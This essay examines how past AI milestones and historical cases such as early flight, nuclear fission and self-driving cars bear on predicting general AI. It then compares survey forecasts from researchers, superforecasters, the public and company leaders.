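Mitchell's version of the fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She notes that people had described IBM's Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as first steps toward general intelligence. She doesn't compare how the three systems worked, although that comparison is the best way to tell whether a first step led to further progress.

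Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second on custom chips. It searched possible sequences of moves, scored the resulting positions using thousands of features that engineers had chosen and tuned with help from grandmasters, and picked the move that led to the best score it could force. Later chess programs kept this kind of search, but it was of little use even for Go, where a player has several times as many legal moves and no one could write a good formula for scoring a position. Deep Blue could not learn a new task from a description or an example.

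Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Its software analysed each clue, searched a large store of text for hundreds of candidate answers and ran many programs that scored the evidence for each. A statistical model trained on old *Jeopardy!* questions combined the scores into a confidence level, and Watson pressed the buzzer if that level was high enough. When the category was US cities, it once answered "Toronto", because the software treated the category as only one piece of evidence among many.

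IBM then tried to sell Watson as a medical adviser. According to Mitchell, one of the company's executives claimed that it could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved a Watson project after spending about $62 million, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. Chatbots that search the web before answering resemble Watson's first stage, but they weren't built on the rest of its design. Watson fits Mitchell's argument well because its win depended on conditions that don't exist in a cancer ward. The questions had short factual answers, Watson had thousands of past examples to train on, and there was no penalty for staying silent.

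GPT-3, released in 2020, was a network of 175 billion weights trained to predict the next token of text. It was often wrong and easily confused. Its unusual feature was few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. A user could type three English words with their French equivalents and then a fourth English word, and the model would supply the French. Users could also show it how to correct grammar or classify complaints in this way.

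The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Mitchell's third example. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it misleading to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, because few-shot learning is a way of handling tasks with little data.

The later progress of language models supports Ngo. With further training in reasoning and tool use, models of the same basic kind improved from a METR time horizon of seconds to one of hours. They also became able to do kinds of work that GPT-3 couldn't do at all, such as operating a computer. Deep Blue and Watson did not lead to any comparable line of systems.

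Mitchell can still reply that AI systems can improve without getting closer to general intelligence. She expected common sense to be the obstacle, as Dreyfus did, and the car wash question shows that models in 2026 could still miss a requirement that most people notice. Developers also needed more than GPT-3's approach, since even the very large GPT-4.5 scored below smaller models trained to reason. GPT-3 was a first step toward far broader systems, which is more than Mitchell allowed in 2021, but no one can yet say whether it was a step toward a general one.

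Her paper also lists self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had turned out much harder to develop than expected. This judgment is easier to check. ChatGPT appeared less than two years later, and within a few more years hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots every week. Housekeeping robots still needed human operators in 2026. All three technologies had looked equally stuck in 2021, and their history of disappointment was no help in predicting which would arrive first.

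### Why the first impressive feats mislead

People who work on AI sometimes complain that the public stops calling a feat "AI" as soon as a machine achieves it. Yudkowsky thinks the public has a point, because the tasks machines master first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated.

Suppose people believe that chess, translation, mathematical proof and running an office all need 60 points of general ability on some scale, when they really need 20, 45, 60 and 90. Machines will master chess first, when they reach 20 points, and anyone who believes that chess needs 60 will think they are three times as capable as they are. When machines master translation at 45 points, the same belief will overstate their ability by only a third, and when they master mathematical proof at 60, it will be correct. The overestimate is largest for the first feat and shrinks as more follow, provided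 that the same system achieves them, since a separate program for each task might need no general ability.

The method behind an AI achievement matters more than the achievement itself as evidence about future systems. Yudkowsky saw Deep Blue's win as mostly a lesson about chess, because its techniques didn't generalize. He took AlphaGo's 2016 win at Go as evidence that existing techniques would go further toward generality than he had expected, though he didn't think AlphaGo's method would itself lead to a general system. AlphaGo trained one neural network to suggest promising moves, at first by imitating human games, and another to estimate who was winning, so no one had to write down what makes a good Go position. It then improved by playing against itself and used both networks to guide its search.

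The next two years partly confirmed his reading. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and its successor AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go. This method was much more general than Deep Blue's, whose engineers would have had to start almost from scratch to play shogi or Go. But AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, and each network was as narrow as Deep Blue. It could also learn only games with exact rules and a clear winner, in which it could play itself millions of times.

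Ngo pointed out that the same history can support optimism. If chess and Go turned out to need less intelligence than they seemed to, then mathematics and physics might too. Another commenter answered that chess and Go have a fixed board and a limited number of legal moves, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that open-ended subjects need a fully general system. The selection argument implies only that the first feats reveal less about machines than they seem to, and it doesn't establish how many other tasks people have overrated.

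### Flight in 1901

The first opposing story is about Wilbur Wright. In Yudkowsky's version, Wilbur told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave to the Aéro Club de France in November 1908, in which he added that the mistake had shocked him so much that he had "ever since refrained from all prediction".

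Other versions of Wilbur's prediction give different timeframes. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes an account in which Wilbur recalled predicting that people would fly someday, but "not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. Even Wilbur's own accounts date from after events had proved him wrong. His pessimism in 1901 is well supported, but the exact figure of fifty years is not.

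Wright kept making forecasts. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, written in January 1908, ten months before the speech, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to work out how to fly independently. He mocked three rivals who had predicted that someone in France would surpass the brothers within three months, which no one had done in two years. Yet Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris that same month, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909. The rivals had been far too optimistic, but Wright, who knew more about flying than anyone, again seems to have been too pessimistic.

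The reason for Wilbur's gloom in 1901 is more useful than the number. That summer's glider had set a distance record of 389 feet, but it produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. They were using a standard formula:

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient came from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The constant *k*, known as Smeaton's coefficient, was 0.005, a value that engineers had accepted for almost 150 years.

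The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes how the Wright brothers found the error in their lift calculations. They mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a horizontal bicycle wheel. According to Lilienthal's tables, the forces on the two should have balanced, but the wheel turned when the brothers rode the device through Dayton. They then built a wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings at many angles. By mid-December 1901 they knew that the tables were mostly correct and that Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. The modern value is about 0.0033, so the old one overestimated lift by about 50 percent. The brothers also found a more efficient curve for the wing.

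Wilbur's forecast was therefore out of date within about four months. A gap between two numbers had discouraged him, but he and Orville could measure each part of the formula until they found the cause. A newspaper reader had no such information. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* quotes an editorial, published 69 days before the first powered flight, that put a working flying machine one to ten million years away. That estimate was based on how long birds might take to evolve wings, which was a real precedent for flight but had nothing in common with the way the Wrights worked.

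### Nuclear energy in 1933 and 1939

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, famously dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" in 1933. Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford was talking about energy from fission, but he can't have been, because no one discovered fission until the end of 1938.

In his speech, which *Nature* reported in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Rutherford reviewed experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms to change one element into another. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that split lithium atoms with fast protons. Rutherford warned people who hoped to get power from such transmutations that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

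With that limit, Rutherford was right. A proton that hits a lithium nucleus can release many times its own energy, but nearly all the protons miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a million hits and each hit returns twenty times the energy of one proton. The machine would recover 0.002% of the energy in the beam. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, compares generating power this way to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine. Splitting the atom with protons was an impressive first step that didn't lead to a power station, so Rutherford's warning was a sound use of the first-step argument. Nine years later, however, Enrico Fermi's team started a nuclear reactor by a different method.

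The other route was a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons to split others. Leo Szilard thought of it in September 1933, the month of Rutherford's speech, but he couldn't find an element that would work. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. The next day Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted the paper that revealed the fission of uranium. Szilard heard about it in early January and cancelled his letter that month, as he recalls in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. He is a better example than Rutherford of someone losing hope just before a discovery, because he had given up on the technique that succeeded.

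The story about Fermi comes from the same reminiscences. In Yudkowsky's version, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, retells the story for the debate about AI. In its account, Fermi answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him whether chain reactions were realistic.

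In Szilard's account, Rabi passed on a request to keep the subject secret because a chain reaction might lead to bombs, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%, that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky's figure of 90% against is right, but "impossible" is too strong, because Fermi had already thought of the chain reaction independently and was preparing an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard is also the only witness, and he had been on the winning side of the argument.

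Fermi's estimate didn't last long either. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons after one afternoon's work, and Fermi's experiment soon detected them too. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, reports that measurements that month gave about two new neutrons for each one absorbed.

The problem was then whether the neutrons from each fission would cause more than one further fission on average. If the average is 1.1, one fission leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth generation, but if it is 0.9, the reaction dies out. The physicists needed a material that would slow the neutrons down without absorbing too many. Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson thought water would work until George Placzek pointed out an error in their reasoning. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite was very promising. Argonne National Laboratory's *The "Last Universal Scientist"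 Takes Charge* describes a self-sustaining reaction as a strong possibility by 1940. Fermi's team achieved one in Chicago on 2 December 1942, using graphite.

Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that net power from fission was fifty years away, but he admits he has lost the reference, so the claim is best left out.

These stories show that experts can be pessimistic shortly before a success, but not how often success soon follows pessimism, because people rarely tell stories about experts who correctly predicted that something was far off. Yudkowsky makes the same point, noting that people also thought flight was decades away when it really was decades away.

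### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars complicate both sets of precedents because the technique worked long before the product arrived. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan crossed the United States, steering itself for about 98% of the way while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2005 a Stanford car drove itself over a 132-mile desert course. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a driverless Google car.

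Forecasters took these demonstrations to mean that the finished product was close. Mitchell collects their predictions for 2020, including a *Business Insider* claim that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year. In October 2020, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

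By early 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It was expanding quickly, so the number in late 2026 may well be higher. But its cars worked only in areas the company had prepared for, and no one sold a car that could drive itself everywhere a person can. The service reached the public 25 years after the minivan's trip, and five years later most people still couldn't use it.

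Much of the delay came from the standard of reliability. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A car that completes a 132-mile course has shown that it can drive, but almost nothing about whether it kills people less often than that. If a fleet has had no deaths, the distance it must cover to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below a given level is

miles needed = 3 / death rate

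which comes to about 250 million miles. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are much more common, but each change to the software also raises the question of whether the old evidence still applies.

A coding agent faces a lower standard in many jobs, because a programmer can run tests and discard a bad result. An assistant that unlocks doors or pays bills is more like a self-driving car. The history of self-driving cars is therefore a good precedent for how long people may wait before they can trust an AI system with consequential work. It is a weaker precedent for when a general system will first exist, since a laboratory can demonstrate one long before anyone should rely on it.

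### Choosing a precedent

Someone who argues from history can get almost any answer by choosing the example.

| Starting point | Goal | Time taken | Did the original technique reach the goal? | Was there a measurable trend or gap? | Was the missing part known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program beats a beginner, 1956 | Victory over the world champion, 1997 | about 41 years | partly, with far more computing power | little improvement by 1965 | no |
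| Minivan steers across the US, 1995 | Driverless taxis open to the public, 2020 | 25 years | no, developers replaced most of it | yes, in later road tests | partly, rare situations |
| Rutherford's warning, 1933 | First reactor, 1942 | about 9 years | no | no | no |
| Fermi's 10% estimate, early 1939 | First reactor, 1942 | almost 4 years | yes | yes, from March 1939 | yes, by that summer |
| Wilbur Wright's gloom, 1901 | Powered flight, 1903 | a little over 2 years | yes | yes, measured lift | yes, by that December |

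In the two cases with the shortest waits, the technique carried over, people could measure how far they still had to go, and someone soon identified what was missing. There are good reasons to expect these features to help. When the technique is shared, present results apply to the future system. Measurement lets people see whether the distance is shrinking, and a known missing part gives engineers something to work on. But five famous examples can't prove that these features predict quick success, especially when we know how each one ended.

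The old Siri has none of these features. The best current systems don't use its list of intents, so a person who concluded that Siri would never become a general AI was right about the technique, as Rutherford was about proton beams. But that conclusion didn't apply to language models, which came from a different technique.

Frontier models are harder to classify. They share a technique with their immediate successors, and researchers can measure a trend on work that a computer can check. But researchers disagree about what the models lack. Mitchell's answer is common sense, while the failures in METR's tests suggest it is judgment about work that is hard to score. These may be one problem, several, or symptoms of something no one has identified. Yudkowsky argues that to know general AI is decades away, we would need to understand it well enough to say which pieces are missing and how hard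 they are to get. We would need the same understanding to know that it is two years away.

In this respect, AI today is in a similar position to flight in August 1901, when the Wrights knew their glider fell short but not why. It also resembles machine translation in 1960, when Bar-Hillel saw that the remaining problems were hard but no one knew how to solve them. The Wrights made their first powered flight a little over two years later, while good machine translation took more than half a century.

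## What researchers, forecasters and the public infer

Whether AI today is closer to flight in 1901 or to machine translation in 1960 is a matter of judgment, and pollsters have collected such judgments from thousands of people. These surveys show what people conclude from the systems they know, but most of the forecasts can't be checked yet because their dates haven't arrived.

### The public

After companies had begun to rebuild their assistants around language models, YouGov asked people how they use Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. According to Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Are Just Alexa All Over Again*, 59% checked the weather, 51% played music, 47% looked up answers and 40% set alarms and timers. Only 14% shopped through an assistant. More than a quarter of users said their biggest problem was that the assistant didn't understand their requests, and 10% said it was not as smart as they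 had expected.

Gizmodo concludes that people have barely changed how they use these products. This is plausible because the old assistants could already do all the popular tasks on the list. But Gizmodo cites no earlier survey for comparison, and Apple had not yet replaced the model behind Siri. If Gizmodo is right, better assistants may do little to correct people's picture of AI. Someone who only asks Alexa for the weather gets the same forecast from the new version as from the old, so they have no reason to notice that it has improved.

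These figures describe habits. To test whether people reason from Siri to the future of AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people which products they use and when they expect general systems. Surveys of attitudes don't test this. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% and 56% in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. Low figures don't show that people expect little of AI, since a person may dislike it because they expect it to become very capable.

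The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

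The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, first in mid-2025 and again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The best score on Epoch's index rose by almost 12 points between August 2025 and April 2026, while Siri hardly changed. The public's small revision is consistent with people judging AI by their assistants, but also with their following AI news less closely than the other groups.

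### One question in two wordings

Researchers know the technology far better, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Most of those who replied gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years.

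A smaller group instead estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 122 years. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

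The forecasts for individual jobs are just as hard to reconcile. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, yet expected the automation of AI research to take 109 years.

Grace and colleagues found a second effect of wording. They asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, such as 50%, and others for the chance within a given number of years, such as 25. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, shows that respondents given fixed years made later forecasts. Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

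The research group AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines better at every task | 50% chance that every occupation is automatable | Gap |
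|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The changes in the forecasts deserve more trust than the dates because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. Since 2022, the forecasts have moved earlier under both wordings. The largest move in the first forecast, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was becoming popular. Researchers who repeatedly revise in one direction may be reacting too slowly to the evidence. However, there have been only two revisions, and AI Impacts expanded its sample from two publication venues to six in 2023.

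The forecast dates are less informative. In 2016, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's forecast, but researchers who had taken their first degree in North America expected machines to surpass people at every task 44 years later than those who had taken theirs in Asia. If the forecasts came mainly from technical evidence, where someone studied should hardly matter. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The newest forecasts were also 21 months old when they were published, and the best score on Epoch's index had risen by about 24 points in the meantime.

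### Whether current methods are enough

Researchers can also judge whether current methods will lead to AGI without predicting when it will arrive. A panel on the future of AI, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people and published its report in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to the forum post *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

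The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as a verdict on language models, but the question covered current approaches to AI in general. According to The Decoder, the panel's reasons were that current systems plan poorly over long periods, can't learn continuously and lack a person's memory for particular events. Because these reasons concern the systems' design, present failures can be evidence about future systems.

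AI systems are still limited in continuous learning, but they can now complete longer tasks than when the panel was working. METR's 50% time horizon has grown from about 40 minutes for o1, the leading model at the time, to about a work week.

"Scaling current approaches" is also ambiguous, because respondents may have disagreed about whether it includes additions such as training in reasoning. Someone who doubted in 2024 that size alone would be enough has been right so far, given GPT-4.5's weak results, but developers added training in reasoning within months.

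Some AI researchers think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough but still expect it soon or believe it already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the survey, reports that 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. On timing, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. So 54 people thought a breakthrough was required and 68 thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, which means at least 19 of the 103 held both views.

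The survey is too small to represent the field. It also defined a general system fairly modestly, as one that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

### What the forecasters mean by AGI

LEAP's definition is much stricter. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

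Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. But a system that can do most intellectual tasks people do could arrive long before LEAP's AGI, because a system that matched good professionals in every occupation except one would fail LEAP's test.

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by then. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes an earlier group of 33 superforecasters who, in 2022, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. The earlier group used a different definition, which included robotics but did not require long independent projects, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that careful outsiders revised their views after ChatGPT, much as the researchers did.

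LEAP has had problems with wording too. An earlier round described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would choose each description. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", so panelists who expected less had no suitable option. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes the separate point that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 70% sure of slow progress might expect nearly every panelist to recognize it in 2030, and so answer close to 100%. The AGI question avoids this second problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

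### Forecasts that can be checked

In the same spring round, LEAP's panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, which was above the public's year-end forecast and within half an hour of the other two.

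METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra, about a work week at 50% success, comes from new tasks, so it doesn't settle how accurate the three groups' forecasts were. But if Astra's 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon, as METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is about four hours, and all three groups' forecasts were too low. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a horizon of 3.1 hours would reach eight hours in about six months. The forecasts of 2028, 2030 and 2037 for an eight-hour horizon all imply that progress will slow.

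Forecasters sometimes predict benchmark progress accurately. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a similar exercise for 2025, in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The participants were unusually bullish, with a median date of 2030 for machines better than people at every cognitive task. Their accuracy over one year is some evidence that they understood the current trend, but much weaker evidence for the 2030 date, because a trend can hold for a year and then stop.

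Longer-range forecasts have missed in both directions. In 2016, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at high-school essays by 2026. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated language models at least as good as the median skilled adult at short essays. That is early, but not extremely so given that the forecast was only for a 50% chance.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, who estimated what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median estimate was 21.5% for 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028. No one has measured the share, but 40% by 2023 looks too high, because the best chatbots that year were not reliable at most tasks and robots could do little housework.

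In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. His forecast was clearly too high, since the best agents in December 2025 still failed about half of software tasks that take a person five hours.

The two forecasts that were too high concerned work or intelligence in general, while those that were accurate or too low concerned particular skills. We would expect this if models improve fastest on tasks that developers can define and score. A handful of cases can't establish the pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that forecasters who predict benchmark results well can also predict general AI.

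### Whether insiders see further

The heads of AI companies expect general systems much sooner than most of the experts in these surveys do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than such statements predict.

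Academics and staff at the companies differ in a similar way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Both groups accepted that AI might improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. The large surveys mostly reflect the views of people outside the leading companies. Portfolio notes that those companies' researchers are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' sample, because they now publish less in the venues the survey draws from.

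Insiders have better evidence than most users. They work with the strongest models every day, including unreleased ones, while the users of free voice products whom Karpathy describes see something much weaker. But academics can also use the best public models, often within months of their completion. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month head start amounts to seven points. That could change a forecast for next year, but it can hardly explain why forecasts differ by two decades, unless insiders also know of methods that will change the trend.

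Self-interest is another possible explanation. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars benefits when investors believe general AI is near, and its employees may own shares. If an executive would predict that general AI is near whether or not it was, the prediction is little evidence either way. Academics have interests too, because there is more demand for their research if the field still needs new ideas.

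People also choose their jobs partly by what they already believe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people attending a conference on human-level AI forecast earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. Someone convinced in 2020 that language models would lead to AGI had a good reason to join OpenAI, so the views of its staff need not come from anything they saw there.

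Experts with different employers also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites LEAP's 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

The superforecasters offer a partial check, because most of them don't build frontier models or depend on the companies that do. They predicted both AGI and the eight-hour milestone somewhat earlier than the experts did, so people outside AI companies can also expect faster progress than the average specialist does. But their median date for AGI was about twenty years later than Amodei's.
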